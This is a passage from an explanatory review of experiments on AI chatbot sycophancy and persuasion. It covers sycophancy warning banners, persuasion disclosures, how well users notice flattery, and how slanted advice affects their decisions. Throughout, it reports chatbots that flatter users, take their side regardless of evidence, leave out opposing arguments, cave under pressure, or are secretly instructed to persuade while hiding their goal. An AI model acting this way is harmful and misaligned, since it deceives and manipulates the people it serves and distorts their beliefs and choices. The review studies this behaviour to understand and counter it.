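- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and mentioned "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

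Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations (d). A d of −0.11 means the group's average was lower by 11% of the typical spread in people's answers. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

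| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both warnings about sycophancy also lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11 for each) and users' interest in coming back to it (−0.15 and −0.11). Neither warning changed how much the chatbot made people feel understood, validated and cared for.

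Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence, and they worry that such labels could give a false sense of protection. That worry is reasonable, but the changes in perception were small. The effect on perceived objectivity was d = 0.11, which means that a randomly chosen user who saw the warning would rate the chatbot as less objective than a randomly chosen user who saw no banner about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Since the warnings barely changed people's opinion of the chatbot, we shouldn't expect them to have changed much else.

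### How much could the experiment have missed?

Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if its whole confidence interval stayed below 0.15 in the helpful direction. Of the four results on influence for the two sycophancy warnings, only the impact banner's effect on willingness to repair meets this standard. The other three intervals include zero but extend to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are undecided under the researchers' own rules.

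The two warnings share their main sentence, so it makes sense to combine them. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, together they lowered users' belief that they were right by 0.085, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. They raised willingness to repair by 0.025, with an interval whose upper end is about 0.12. The data suggest that the warnings had no meaningful effect on willingness to repair, but can't rule out a meaningful effect on users' belief that they were right.

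If the impact banner really lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09, an experiment with about 650 people in each group would get a statistically significant result only a little more than a third of the time.

The claimed gap between perception and influence is also hard to establish from these numbers. The impact banner significantly lowered perceived objectivity, by 0.11, while the 0.09 drop in belief in being right was not significant. But these two effects are nearly the same size, and the difference between them is not statistically distinguishable. The contrast with moral trust is larger but could still be due to chance.

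Some of the apparent change in perception may be participants repeating what they had read. A banner that says the chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong strongly hints at the answer to a later question about how objective it was, so participants could give that answer without having changed their minds about the chatbot. The banners gave no such hint about who was right in a quarrel with a friend.

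### What would full correction look like?

Everyone in the experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell what share of its influence the warnings removed. If the chatbot raises people's belief that they are right by 0.3 standard deviations, the impact banner's estimated effect of 0.09 would be a 30% reduction in that influence, or two thirds at the top of the confidence interval. If the chatbot raises that belief by a full standard deviation, the reduction would be 9%, or 20% at the top of the interval.

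A comparison group with an impartial chatbot would help, but it wouldn't show how much users should discount a sycophantic one. Suppose a user is 70% sure she was right in an argument with a friend. Trusting the sycophantic chatbot would raise her confidence to 85%, while an impartial one would lower it to 50% by pointing out her friend's side of the story. The chatbot in the experiment always took the user's side, so its support was no evidence that she was right, and a user who knew this and reasoned perfectly would stay at 70%. She would still be 20 points more confident than someone who had talked to the impartial chatbot, because she wouldn't have heard her friend's side.

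To measure how much users discount a chatbot's agreement, researchers would need to know what users believed before the conversation, or what similar users believe who had no such conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked users about their beliefs only afterwards. If most of them were already convinced they were right, the chatbot may not have been able to make them much surer, and a warning would have had little to undo.

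The same problem is more severe for willingness to repair. The chatbot had instructions not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it. A user could therefore dismiss every compliment and still finish the conversation without thinking about apologising. She would have to remember to consider something that wasn't on the screen, as did the participants in Enke's experiment, who knew that a computer was hiding numbers from them.

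The warnings were one or two sentences long and described only what the chatbot "may" do. Any effect they had on the chatbot's influence was too small for this experiment to detect, which is not enough evidence to conclude that warnings do nothing.

Because the banner said "may", even a user who read it carefully wouldn't know how often the chatbot flattered people. In the fasting example, the correct discount was a third or three quarters of the naive reader's change in belief, depending on how often the chatbot agreed regardless of the evidence, and the banner's wording fits both cases. A perfectly rational reader could therefore have corrected too little in this experiment, because the warning didn't say that the chatbot would take her side every time.

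### Other warnings about agreement

Warning users that a chatbot tends to agree with them seems to have similar limits outside personal quarrels. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why people might think less of a chatbot and still believe it. A warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works by making them feel understood. This would fit the department-store experiment, in which students consciously discounted flattery but kept a favourable first reaction. It also fits the finding that the banners didn't make users feel any less understood or cared for. Users may also accept the warning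 as true of other people but not of themselves. Or the warning may make them feel that they understand how the system works, so that they rely on it more. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other.

A general banner also leaves users to work out which replies are flattery. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with a browser extension that checks each reply as it arrives. A second language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, searches the latest exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery or sycophancy. If it finds one, a small marker appears under the reply. Clicking the marker opens an explanation, and the extension highlights the suspect passage where it can.

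The team had 45 frequent chatbot users try the extension for two weeks. Nearly all of them reported being more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour didn't necessarily change visibly. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. A study with 45 people can reliably detect only fairly large changes (about 0.4 standard deviations when it compares the same people before and after), so it would have missed effects like those in the banner experiment. Elangovan and colleagues also focused on how people used chatbots rather than how much they believed each reply. Someone could keep writing the same prompts while taking the answers less seriously.

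### Warnings about persuasion

Other researchers had more success with chatbots that were trying to change people's minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 British adults and asked each for an opinion on one of 60 policy issues. Each then had a short conversation with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

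Participants saw one of three things before the conversation:

- The control group saw no label.
- A second group saw a card with the European Union's label for AI-generated content, and a banner during the chat.
- A third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, by 13.1 points with the AI label alone, and by only 6.3 points when people had also read the instructions. After statistical adjustment, the label and instructions together reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no label (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

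People given the full disclosure also rated the conversation as more manipulative, argued back more and felt colder toward the chatbot, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they hadn't just given up on the conversation.

The disclosure reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations and raised people's awareness that someone had tried to persuade them by 0.49. The sycophancy banners had much smaller effects on both influence and perception, changing belief in being right by 0.08 to 0.09 and moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18. In each experiment, influence changed about half as much as perception. The experiments used different measures, so the similar ratios could be a coincidence, and the results on willingness to repair don't fit the pattern. But the banners may have failed partly because they were weak warnings, and not because perception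 and influence are disconnected.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also used a threshold of 0.15, which in their data equaled 3.7 points, or 29% of the chatbot's effect on the control group. If sycophancy influences users by a similar amount, a warning could remove more than a quarter of that influence and still count as having no meaningful effect.

A warning can apparently work without describing the particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short text explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". The text did not say that this chatbot would do so.

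In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced the average shift by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics with 1,216 people. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which was just short of statistical significance. Some participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree or disagree with a particular statement, and for them the reduction was 3.5 points. Combining the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%.

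The figure of about half is less certain than that interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.1 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, though this is only a rough check because the two averages weight the topics differently. The second experiment also had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and condition, so the percentages for single topics are very noisy.

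But the true share could also be higher than half. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not be persuasion. If 2 of them came from this drift and a warning removed 4, the warning would have removed 63% of the real persuasion rather than 48%.

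Participants who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might also understate how much it influenced them to avoid looking gullible. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment offers some protection against this, because one of the five items in its outcome measure had participants choose which of two charities with opposing aims should receive a $100 donation. The other four items were ordinary survey questions.

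### Intention, source or direction?

Why did warnings about persuasion work when warnings about agreement apparently didn't? The persuasion warnings gave people several pieces of information, and the experiments can rule out some of them as the explanation.

Knowing that the speaker was a machine made no difference. In the British experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group, with or without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

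Knowing who was behind the chatbot didn't stop people from being persuaded either. Everyone in that experiment, including the control group, had heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and their support still rose by more than 12 points.

In the American results, the general warning worked about as well as the one that named the direction of the slant. This is only weak evidence that users don't need to know the direction, because the difference between the two warnings has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, about the size of the general warning's whole effect. Naming the direction could have doubled the benefit without the experiment detecting it. Users could also work out the direction themselves once a chatbot had started to argue with them.

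The successful warnings shared the idea of deliberate persuasion. The British card quoted an order to persuade, and the American text said that models can have motives and select information to suit those motives. The sycophancy banners described a tendency with no purpose behind it. People may find it easier to resist someone who wants something from them than to allow for a defect. The American warning also told people to look for one-sided evidence, whereas a banner about agreement gives users no way to tell deserved agreement from flattery.

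However, the British card doesn't isolate the effect of intention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the card combined a stated purpose, a method and an order to conceal the purpose, so the effect could come from any of these. Learning that a speaker has orders to hide his goal is a reason to doubt his honesty in general. A card that stated a persuasive purpose but included no order to hide it might have had a smaller effect.

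A more basic difference between the experiments is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against what people believed, while the sycophantic chatbots argued for it. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people look for bias mainly when someone disagrees with them. Stanford University (2026) reports that in earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, users rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. A warning about persuasion gives people a reason to keep a view they already like, but to heed a warning about flattery, they have to doubt that view.

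The British experiment offers a little evidence against this explanation. Its chatbot argued for the same position whatever the participant thought, so some people heard arguments for a policy they already supported. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure's effect depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. But supporting a policy is quite different from believing that you treated a friend well, and people who already strongly support a policy can't become much more supportive.

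It is also easier to see that a warning worked when the chatbot argues against the user than when it flatters her. A user who ignores the opposing argument goes back to her original opinion, and researchers can observe the change. If the chatbot praised her instead, her original opinion may be almost the same as the one it encouraged, so they may see little difference when she ignores it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the banner above the sycophantic chatbot state, truthfully, that the chatbot had been instructed to take the user's side. If people then became less sure that they were right, the weak results would probably be due to the lack of a stated intention. If they didn't, agreement itself would be the more likely cause.

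A warning of this kind would be harder to write for an ordinary chatbot, because nobody instructs it to take the user's side and its developer may be trying to prevent sycophancy. An accurate warning would say that people's ratings shaped the chatbot and that people tend to rate agreement highly. This is more of a motive than the banners gave, but less of one than a campaign's secret instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners described the chatbot's behaviour but not the training that can cause it, so their results don't show how people would respond to that explanation.

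### Is less influence a better discount?

None of these experiments measured whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs, so cutting persuasion in half may not have been an improvement. As with the essays written to order, a reader can learn nothing from which side the chatbot takes, but its arguments may still be good. The British chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, and a reader who learned something true from it should have changed her mind somewhat. A shift of 6 points may have been too much, too little or about right.

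Orchinik and Rand are aware of this problem and want future research to make people "more discerning rather than more generally skeptical". Their warning didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI overall. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval ruled out a fall of more than about 2.4. They take this as a sign that the protection was specific to persuasion.

People's stated trust in a chatbot may not show how much it influences them. In the banner experiment, trust fell without a clear change in influence, while Orchinik and Rand's experiments found less influence but no clear change in trust. Stable trust therefore doesn't show that warned users would still believe a chatbot when it was right. To test that, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking to an accurate chatbot, such as one that corrects a false belief. In Clayton and colleagues'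 fake-news experiment, a general warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

These experiments also can't show whether users apply the one-sided discount that Bayes' rule requires, trusting praise less while still taking criticism seriously. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot had instructions never to find fault with the user, so the experiment couldn't distinguish warned users who trusted every reply less from those who discounted only the praise.

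### Labels in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the label with the least evidence behind it, which tells users that they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two American measures as examples of interest in labels. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, became law in October 2025. New York's S9051B, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, targets AI features that its sponsors consider unsafe for minors.

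Ibrahim and colleagues say that recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on telling people that a chatbot is AI. Their basic banner had the same message, and it had no detectable effect on anything they measured. The British result is firmer, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their experiment to test whether the effect of an AI label on persuasion is too small to matter, and the data met their standard for concluding that it is. People already knew what the label said, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

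A label can still be useful for other reasons. It may protect people who think they are talking to a person, and more people could make that mistake with a chatbot that sounds more human than the ones in these experiments. A sycophancy warning might also help even if it doesn't make users better at discounting what the chatbot says. Users who saw one were less interested in returning to the chatbot, and using it less would expose them to less flattery.

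Disclosing intentions would give people information they don't already have, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding such a disclosure to the AI label. Because a disclosure is only as honest as the organisation that writes it, they argue that it should be binding and open to audit. Its effect may also fade as people get used to seeing it, which can't be tested in a single conversation. Most participants in the banner experiment were between 25 and 44, so its results are a poor guide to how a warning would affect the minors that much of this legislation is meant to protect.

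## Do users notice the slant without a warning?

Most chatbot users see no warning about flattery, so they have to notice it themselves. They can usually recognise blatant flattery, especially when asked about it. They are much worse at noticing when the chatbot agrees with them in a matter-of-fact tone or leaves out arguments.

### Blatant flattery

An early experiment suggested that users notice sycophancy and trust the chatbot less, at least when the sycophancy is highly exaggerated. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, half with ordinary ChatGPT and half with a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Of those with ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used and followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 58% of those with the agreeable version. Carro warned that subtler sycophancy might go unnoticed.

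The best evidence that people can recognise sycophancy comes from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), in which participants using a questionnaire rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). If one rating were drawn at random from each group, the highly sycophantic chatbot's would be higher about 95% of the time. However, the questionnaire covered uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, so participants knew what to look for.

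Some users find their own ways to detect flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, from the second half of 2025, from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Users recognised flattery by stock praise such as "Perfect" at the start of a reply, or praise for work they knew was mediocre. Some planted a bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object. Others compared its answer with another source, or noticed that it reversed itself when they reworded the question.

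These people chose to write about the problem, so we can't use their posts to estimate how many users never notice it. Their judgements also weren't always reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective, although OpenAI withdrew an update that same month because it made the model flatter users.

Few of these users seem to have connected the flattery with approval training. By a rough keyword count, about 0.05% of the discussion blamed the training, while many users thought OpenAI had made the chatbot agreeable on purpose to keep them coming back. A user who believed this would know that the chatbot slants its answers toward her own view, but would have no reason to expect a slant toward what raters in general approve of.

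### Noticing it and welcoming it

People who recognise flattery don't always want to correct for it. Noshin and colleagues estimate, again from keyword counts, that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and roughly the same share expressed serious concern. Many of those who welcomed it were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said the chatbot's support had helped them through a crisis.

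People can take comfort from kind words without treating them as evidence that they are right, so welcoming support doesn't necessarily mean failing to discount it. The risk is that they also treat the words as evidence, particularly if flattery still shapes their first reaction after they have dismissed it, as it did for the students with the department-store leaflet.

Other users skipped over the praise. One wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "My eyes automatically jump to where the actual content starts." Skipping the compliments does not correct for any slant in the content itself.

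Users who discover the flattery can also over-correct. ChatGPT had convinced one user that a project would succeed. When the user realised that the chatbot tended to flatter its users, they lost all motivation and quit, even though worthless praise isn't evidence that a project is bad.

### Agreement without compliments

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested what a chatbot says separately from how it says it. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions asked for the user's opinion and then argued for that side, while the other two gave both sides throughout. One version of each kind praised the user, and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

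Participants then rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot had seemed. Sun and Wang combined the answers into an authenticity score from 1 to 7, where higher means more authentic.

| What the chatbot argued | With praise | In a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's side | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Praise made people suspicious only when the chatbot also took their side. In written comments, 26 participants who had talked to that version, probably close to half of the group, were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". When its tone was neutral, the chatbot seemed more authentic if it took the user's side than if it gave both sides.

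The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The effect of taking sides differed significantly between the two tones (p = 0.033), but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the effect was not significant within either tone alone.

Participants rated the one-sided chatbots about as authentic as the balanced ones (3.82 and 3.87, averaged over the two tones). They detected the one-sidedness better when Sun and Wang asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match the participant's, but the difference was still small (4.58 for one-sided chatbots and 4.01 for balanced ones, out of 7).

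Some participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them and thought they had earned it. One man doubted that its programming was the reason, saying, "I think I was making good points".

The neutral one-sided chatbot also had the largest share of users who kept or strengthened their original opinion, at 72.9%, compared with 57.1% for the neutral balanced one. Each group had around 50 people, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Opinions barely changed overall.

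### Missing the difference between two chatbots

Users might find a slant easier to notice if they could compare a sycophantic chatbot with a more honest one. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to support whatever the student believed. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

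Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correcting chatbot also weakened their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one left them in place. Yet the students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

When interviewers asked the 24 students whether they had noticed any difference, 7 described something related to sycophancy, 5 mentioned other things such as formatting, and 12 had noticed nothing. So 71% missed the sycophancy, although with so few students the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly 90%.

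Knowing that chatbots flatter people didn't reliably help students notice it. In the interviews, 12 students described chatbots they had used in their own lives changing answers to agree with them. Eight of those 12 hadn't noticed any sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used, going by the participant numbers that Bo and colleagues give.

The students noticed some of its effects. They gave the correcting chatbot higher ratings for suggesting alternative ideas, and they felt their program had improved more with it. But several blamed their own questions for the difference. One student said the sycophantic chatbot had merely validated ideas, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

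That was a reasonable guess, because Bo and colleagues had designed the chatbots to behave alike whenever a question contained no mistake. Students could see the difference only if they knew when they were wrong. One student similarly said that wrong information is easy to identify in a field you know well.

### Trusting the chatbot that agrees

Users can even take sycophancy for a sign of quality. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot while it was changing their judgement. The table compares these people with others who got replies saying they were in the wrong.

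| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity, it was 6% to 9% higher with the sycophantic replies. In the imagined disputes, participants preferred the reply that contradicted the consensus of Reddit users, who had judged the person to be in the wrong.

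These figures don't measure the effect of flattery alone, because the comparison replies took the opposite side. In the live chat, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in trust may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them, and some of the gap in belief from that chatbot persuading them they were wrong.

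Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". "Frequently" may be too strong, because in an earlier version of the paper they found mentions of objectivity in only 7% of participants' written reflections on sycophantic chatbots. The figure for the other chatbots was 8%, a difference small enough to be chance, so participants weren't noticeably less likely to credit the sycophantic chatbots with objectivity.

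In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This fits the idea that the slant has more effect when people don't notice it, but people may also have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

In the same experiment, people trusted an identical reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. Their general distrust of AI evidently didn't help them discount this reply.

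### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy proposals with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The fourth was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, included for comparison.

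Naveed and Fain also tested each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. The other columns show results from the policy discussions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
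| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They rated the strongly sycophantic version about the same as the ordinary one, although it gave in to almost any challenge in the accuracy test. If they noticed how sycophantic it was, they didn't lower their ratings because of it.

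Naveed and Fain didn't ask users whether they had noticed the slant, and they measured accuracy on different questions from the ones users discussed. Their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to agree, so users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. The objective version moved their ratings 0.36 points further toward disagreement with the proposals than the ordinary version did, though that doesn't necessarily mean they moved away from their starting views or closer to the truth. It was also more likely than the ordinary version to reduce people's confidence. But confidence fell nearly as often with the strongly sycophantic version, and the overall difference between versions was no longer significant after a correction for the number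 of outcomes tested.

### Why deserved agreement hides flattery

In the fasting example, when the user is right, an impartial chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time and the flattering one 92% of the time, so a single agreement hardly helps her tell them apart. When she is wrong, the figures are 20% and 68%. Agreement is then a much stronger sign of flattery, but she can't recognize it as one because she doesn't know she is wrong.

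The more confident she is in her view, therefore, the less suspicious agreement should make her. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be impartial or flattering. If she gives her own view a 50% chance of being true, one agreement should raise her probability of flattery to 62%. If she gives it a 90% chance, the same agreement should raise it only to 55%. A perfectly rational user who is sure of her view will find agreement unremarkable, so the man with the good points seems more reasonable, and his mistake, if he made one, may have been overrating his arguments.

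Reading the answer closely doesn't help much either. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, first without stating a preference and then as a user who preferred the opposite of the model's usual answer. The second answer reversed the first judgement in 5% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed the obvious flattering phrases.

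Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could recognise a reversal from the answer alone. Given one reversed answer and one that wasn't, their best trained detector would on average pick the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two small language models without special training would be right 59% and 54% of the time. Unlike the software, a real user knows what preference she expressed, but she doesn't have thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

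Gradual agreement may be especially hard to notice. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that people who discussed their opinions with a chatbot over several turns noticed much less convergence between its position and theirs than had occurred. They also rated a chatbot personalised to them as no more sycophantic than a standard one.

### Tone and missing arguments

Tone is the cue users mention most readily. Reddit users pointed to stock praise, and several students in Bo and colleagues' study treated an upbeat, agreeable manner as a sign that a chatbot might be wrong. One said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". In Sun and Wang's experiment, one-sidedness raised suspicion only when praise came with it.

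However, tone is a poor guide to how much a reply will influence someone. Cheng and colleagues wrote the same replies in a warm, friendly style and in a neutral, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. Users therefore have no good reason to be less wary of a chatbot because it sounds impersonal.

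Users mostly don't notice which arguments a chatbot leaves out. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic chatbot's messages raised the other person's perspective, while the comparison chatbot did so much more often. A user who reads "your reaction was understandable" doesn't notice that her friend's side of the story is missing. Bo and colleagues' students gave the correcting chatbot more credit for alternative ideas, but they had used both chatbots and could compare them. Even then, most didn't recognise the other chatbot's omission of those ideas as a form of agreement.

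If developers try to make a chatbot less sycophantic by removing its compliments but leave its one-sided selection of arguments, users will lose the cue they rely on most, and the chatbot may influence them just as much as before.

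## Do users correct for the slant in the decisions they make?

A user who doesn't notice a chatbot's slant may still make a sensible decision, either because she allows for the slant without thinking about it or because the reply contains enough useful information to outweigh it. In an experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot, even though it mostly gave each of them arguments for their own side. So the slant did less harm than most experts expected. But the result doesn't show that users corrected for it, because users who took everything at face value could have produced the same pattern.

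### Thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much of $1,000 to invest in a stock fund or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect the participants' pay.

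For each decision, participants first said which of two ways they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot had instructions designed to mimic products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one was also instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each conversation opened with an editable standard message describing the decision and the participant's leaning.

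To measure the slant, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. By their regression, the ordinary chatbot raised a typical argument about 40% of the time with users whose leaning it supported and 26% of the time with users whose leaning it opposed. (Their own figure for this difference, 29 points, adds together the effects on arguments for each side.)

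The table shows how each chatbot changed people's choices compared with deciding alone, in standard deviations. "Up" means leaning toward the larger number or amount, such as investing more.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | 61.9% | 77.3% |
| Change among users leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among users leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
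| Change in the gap between them (95% confidence interval) | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Change in the gap in confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one left it roughly unchanged. This result also counts against the idea that flattery backfires by making users suspicious of their own leanings, since the more sycophantic chatbot should then have brought the groups closer together than the ordinary one did.

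The last row, which measures how sure people were that the right choice lay on the side they had leaned toward, is less reassuring. The more sycophantic chatbot raised that confidence. Useful advice could justify the increase, but this chatbot gave fewer facts than the ordinary one, and fewer right answers where one existed. It seems to have made people more confident in their starting positions without changing their choices.

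About a third of the headline convergence depends on three tasks with only two options. There, random switching tends to bring the groups together, because someone who has already picked her preferred option can only move away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the gap closed by 0.14 standard deviations rather than 0.22. The convergence was also smaller in moral tasks (0.07) than in the others (0.16), though both that difference and the convergence in moral tasks could be due to chance.

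The ordinary chatbot didn't just add noise, though. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

A study that compared only average choices would have missed nearly all of this, because the two groups moved toward each other by similar amounts. An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is hard to interpret for the same reason. Participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more sycophantic than the human advisers but also more trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. Participants may have ignored the advice, or it may have moved generous and less generous people in opposite directions.

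### What experts expected and how other chatbots compare

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, to predict the effect of the ordinary chatbot. About 85% expected it to be sycophantic. When told to assume that it was, 82% expected it to push the two groups apart, and senior researchers were about as likely to predict this as junior ones. The question about sycophancy came first, which may have encouraged pessimistic forecasts. Even so, the researchers seem to have overestimated the slant's effect on decisions, underestimated the value of the information that came with it, or both.

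Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether the experiment's ordinary chatbot was unusually frank, which would have made the result matter less. They sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 74% were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic one. There was no significant trend in slant since 2024.

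This comparison covers only each model's first reply to a short message about a fairly impersonal decision, so it can't show how slanted the models become after an hour of conversation or when the user is upset about a quarrel.

Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' study of personal disputes, people preferred the sycophantic replies, but the alternative was a chatbot that condemned the user.

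### How expecting the slant could help

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the convergence may occur because people already expect chatbots to take their side and correct for it. In their model, each user subtracts the slant she expects and then averages the result with her own view.

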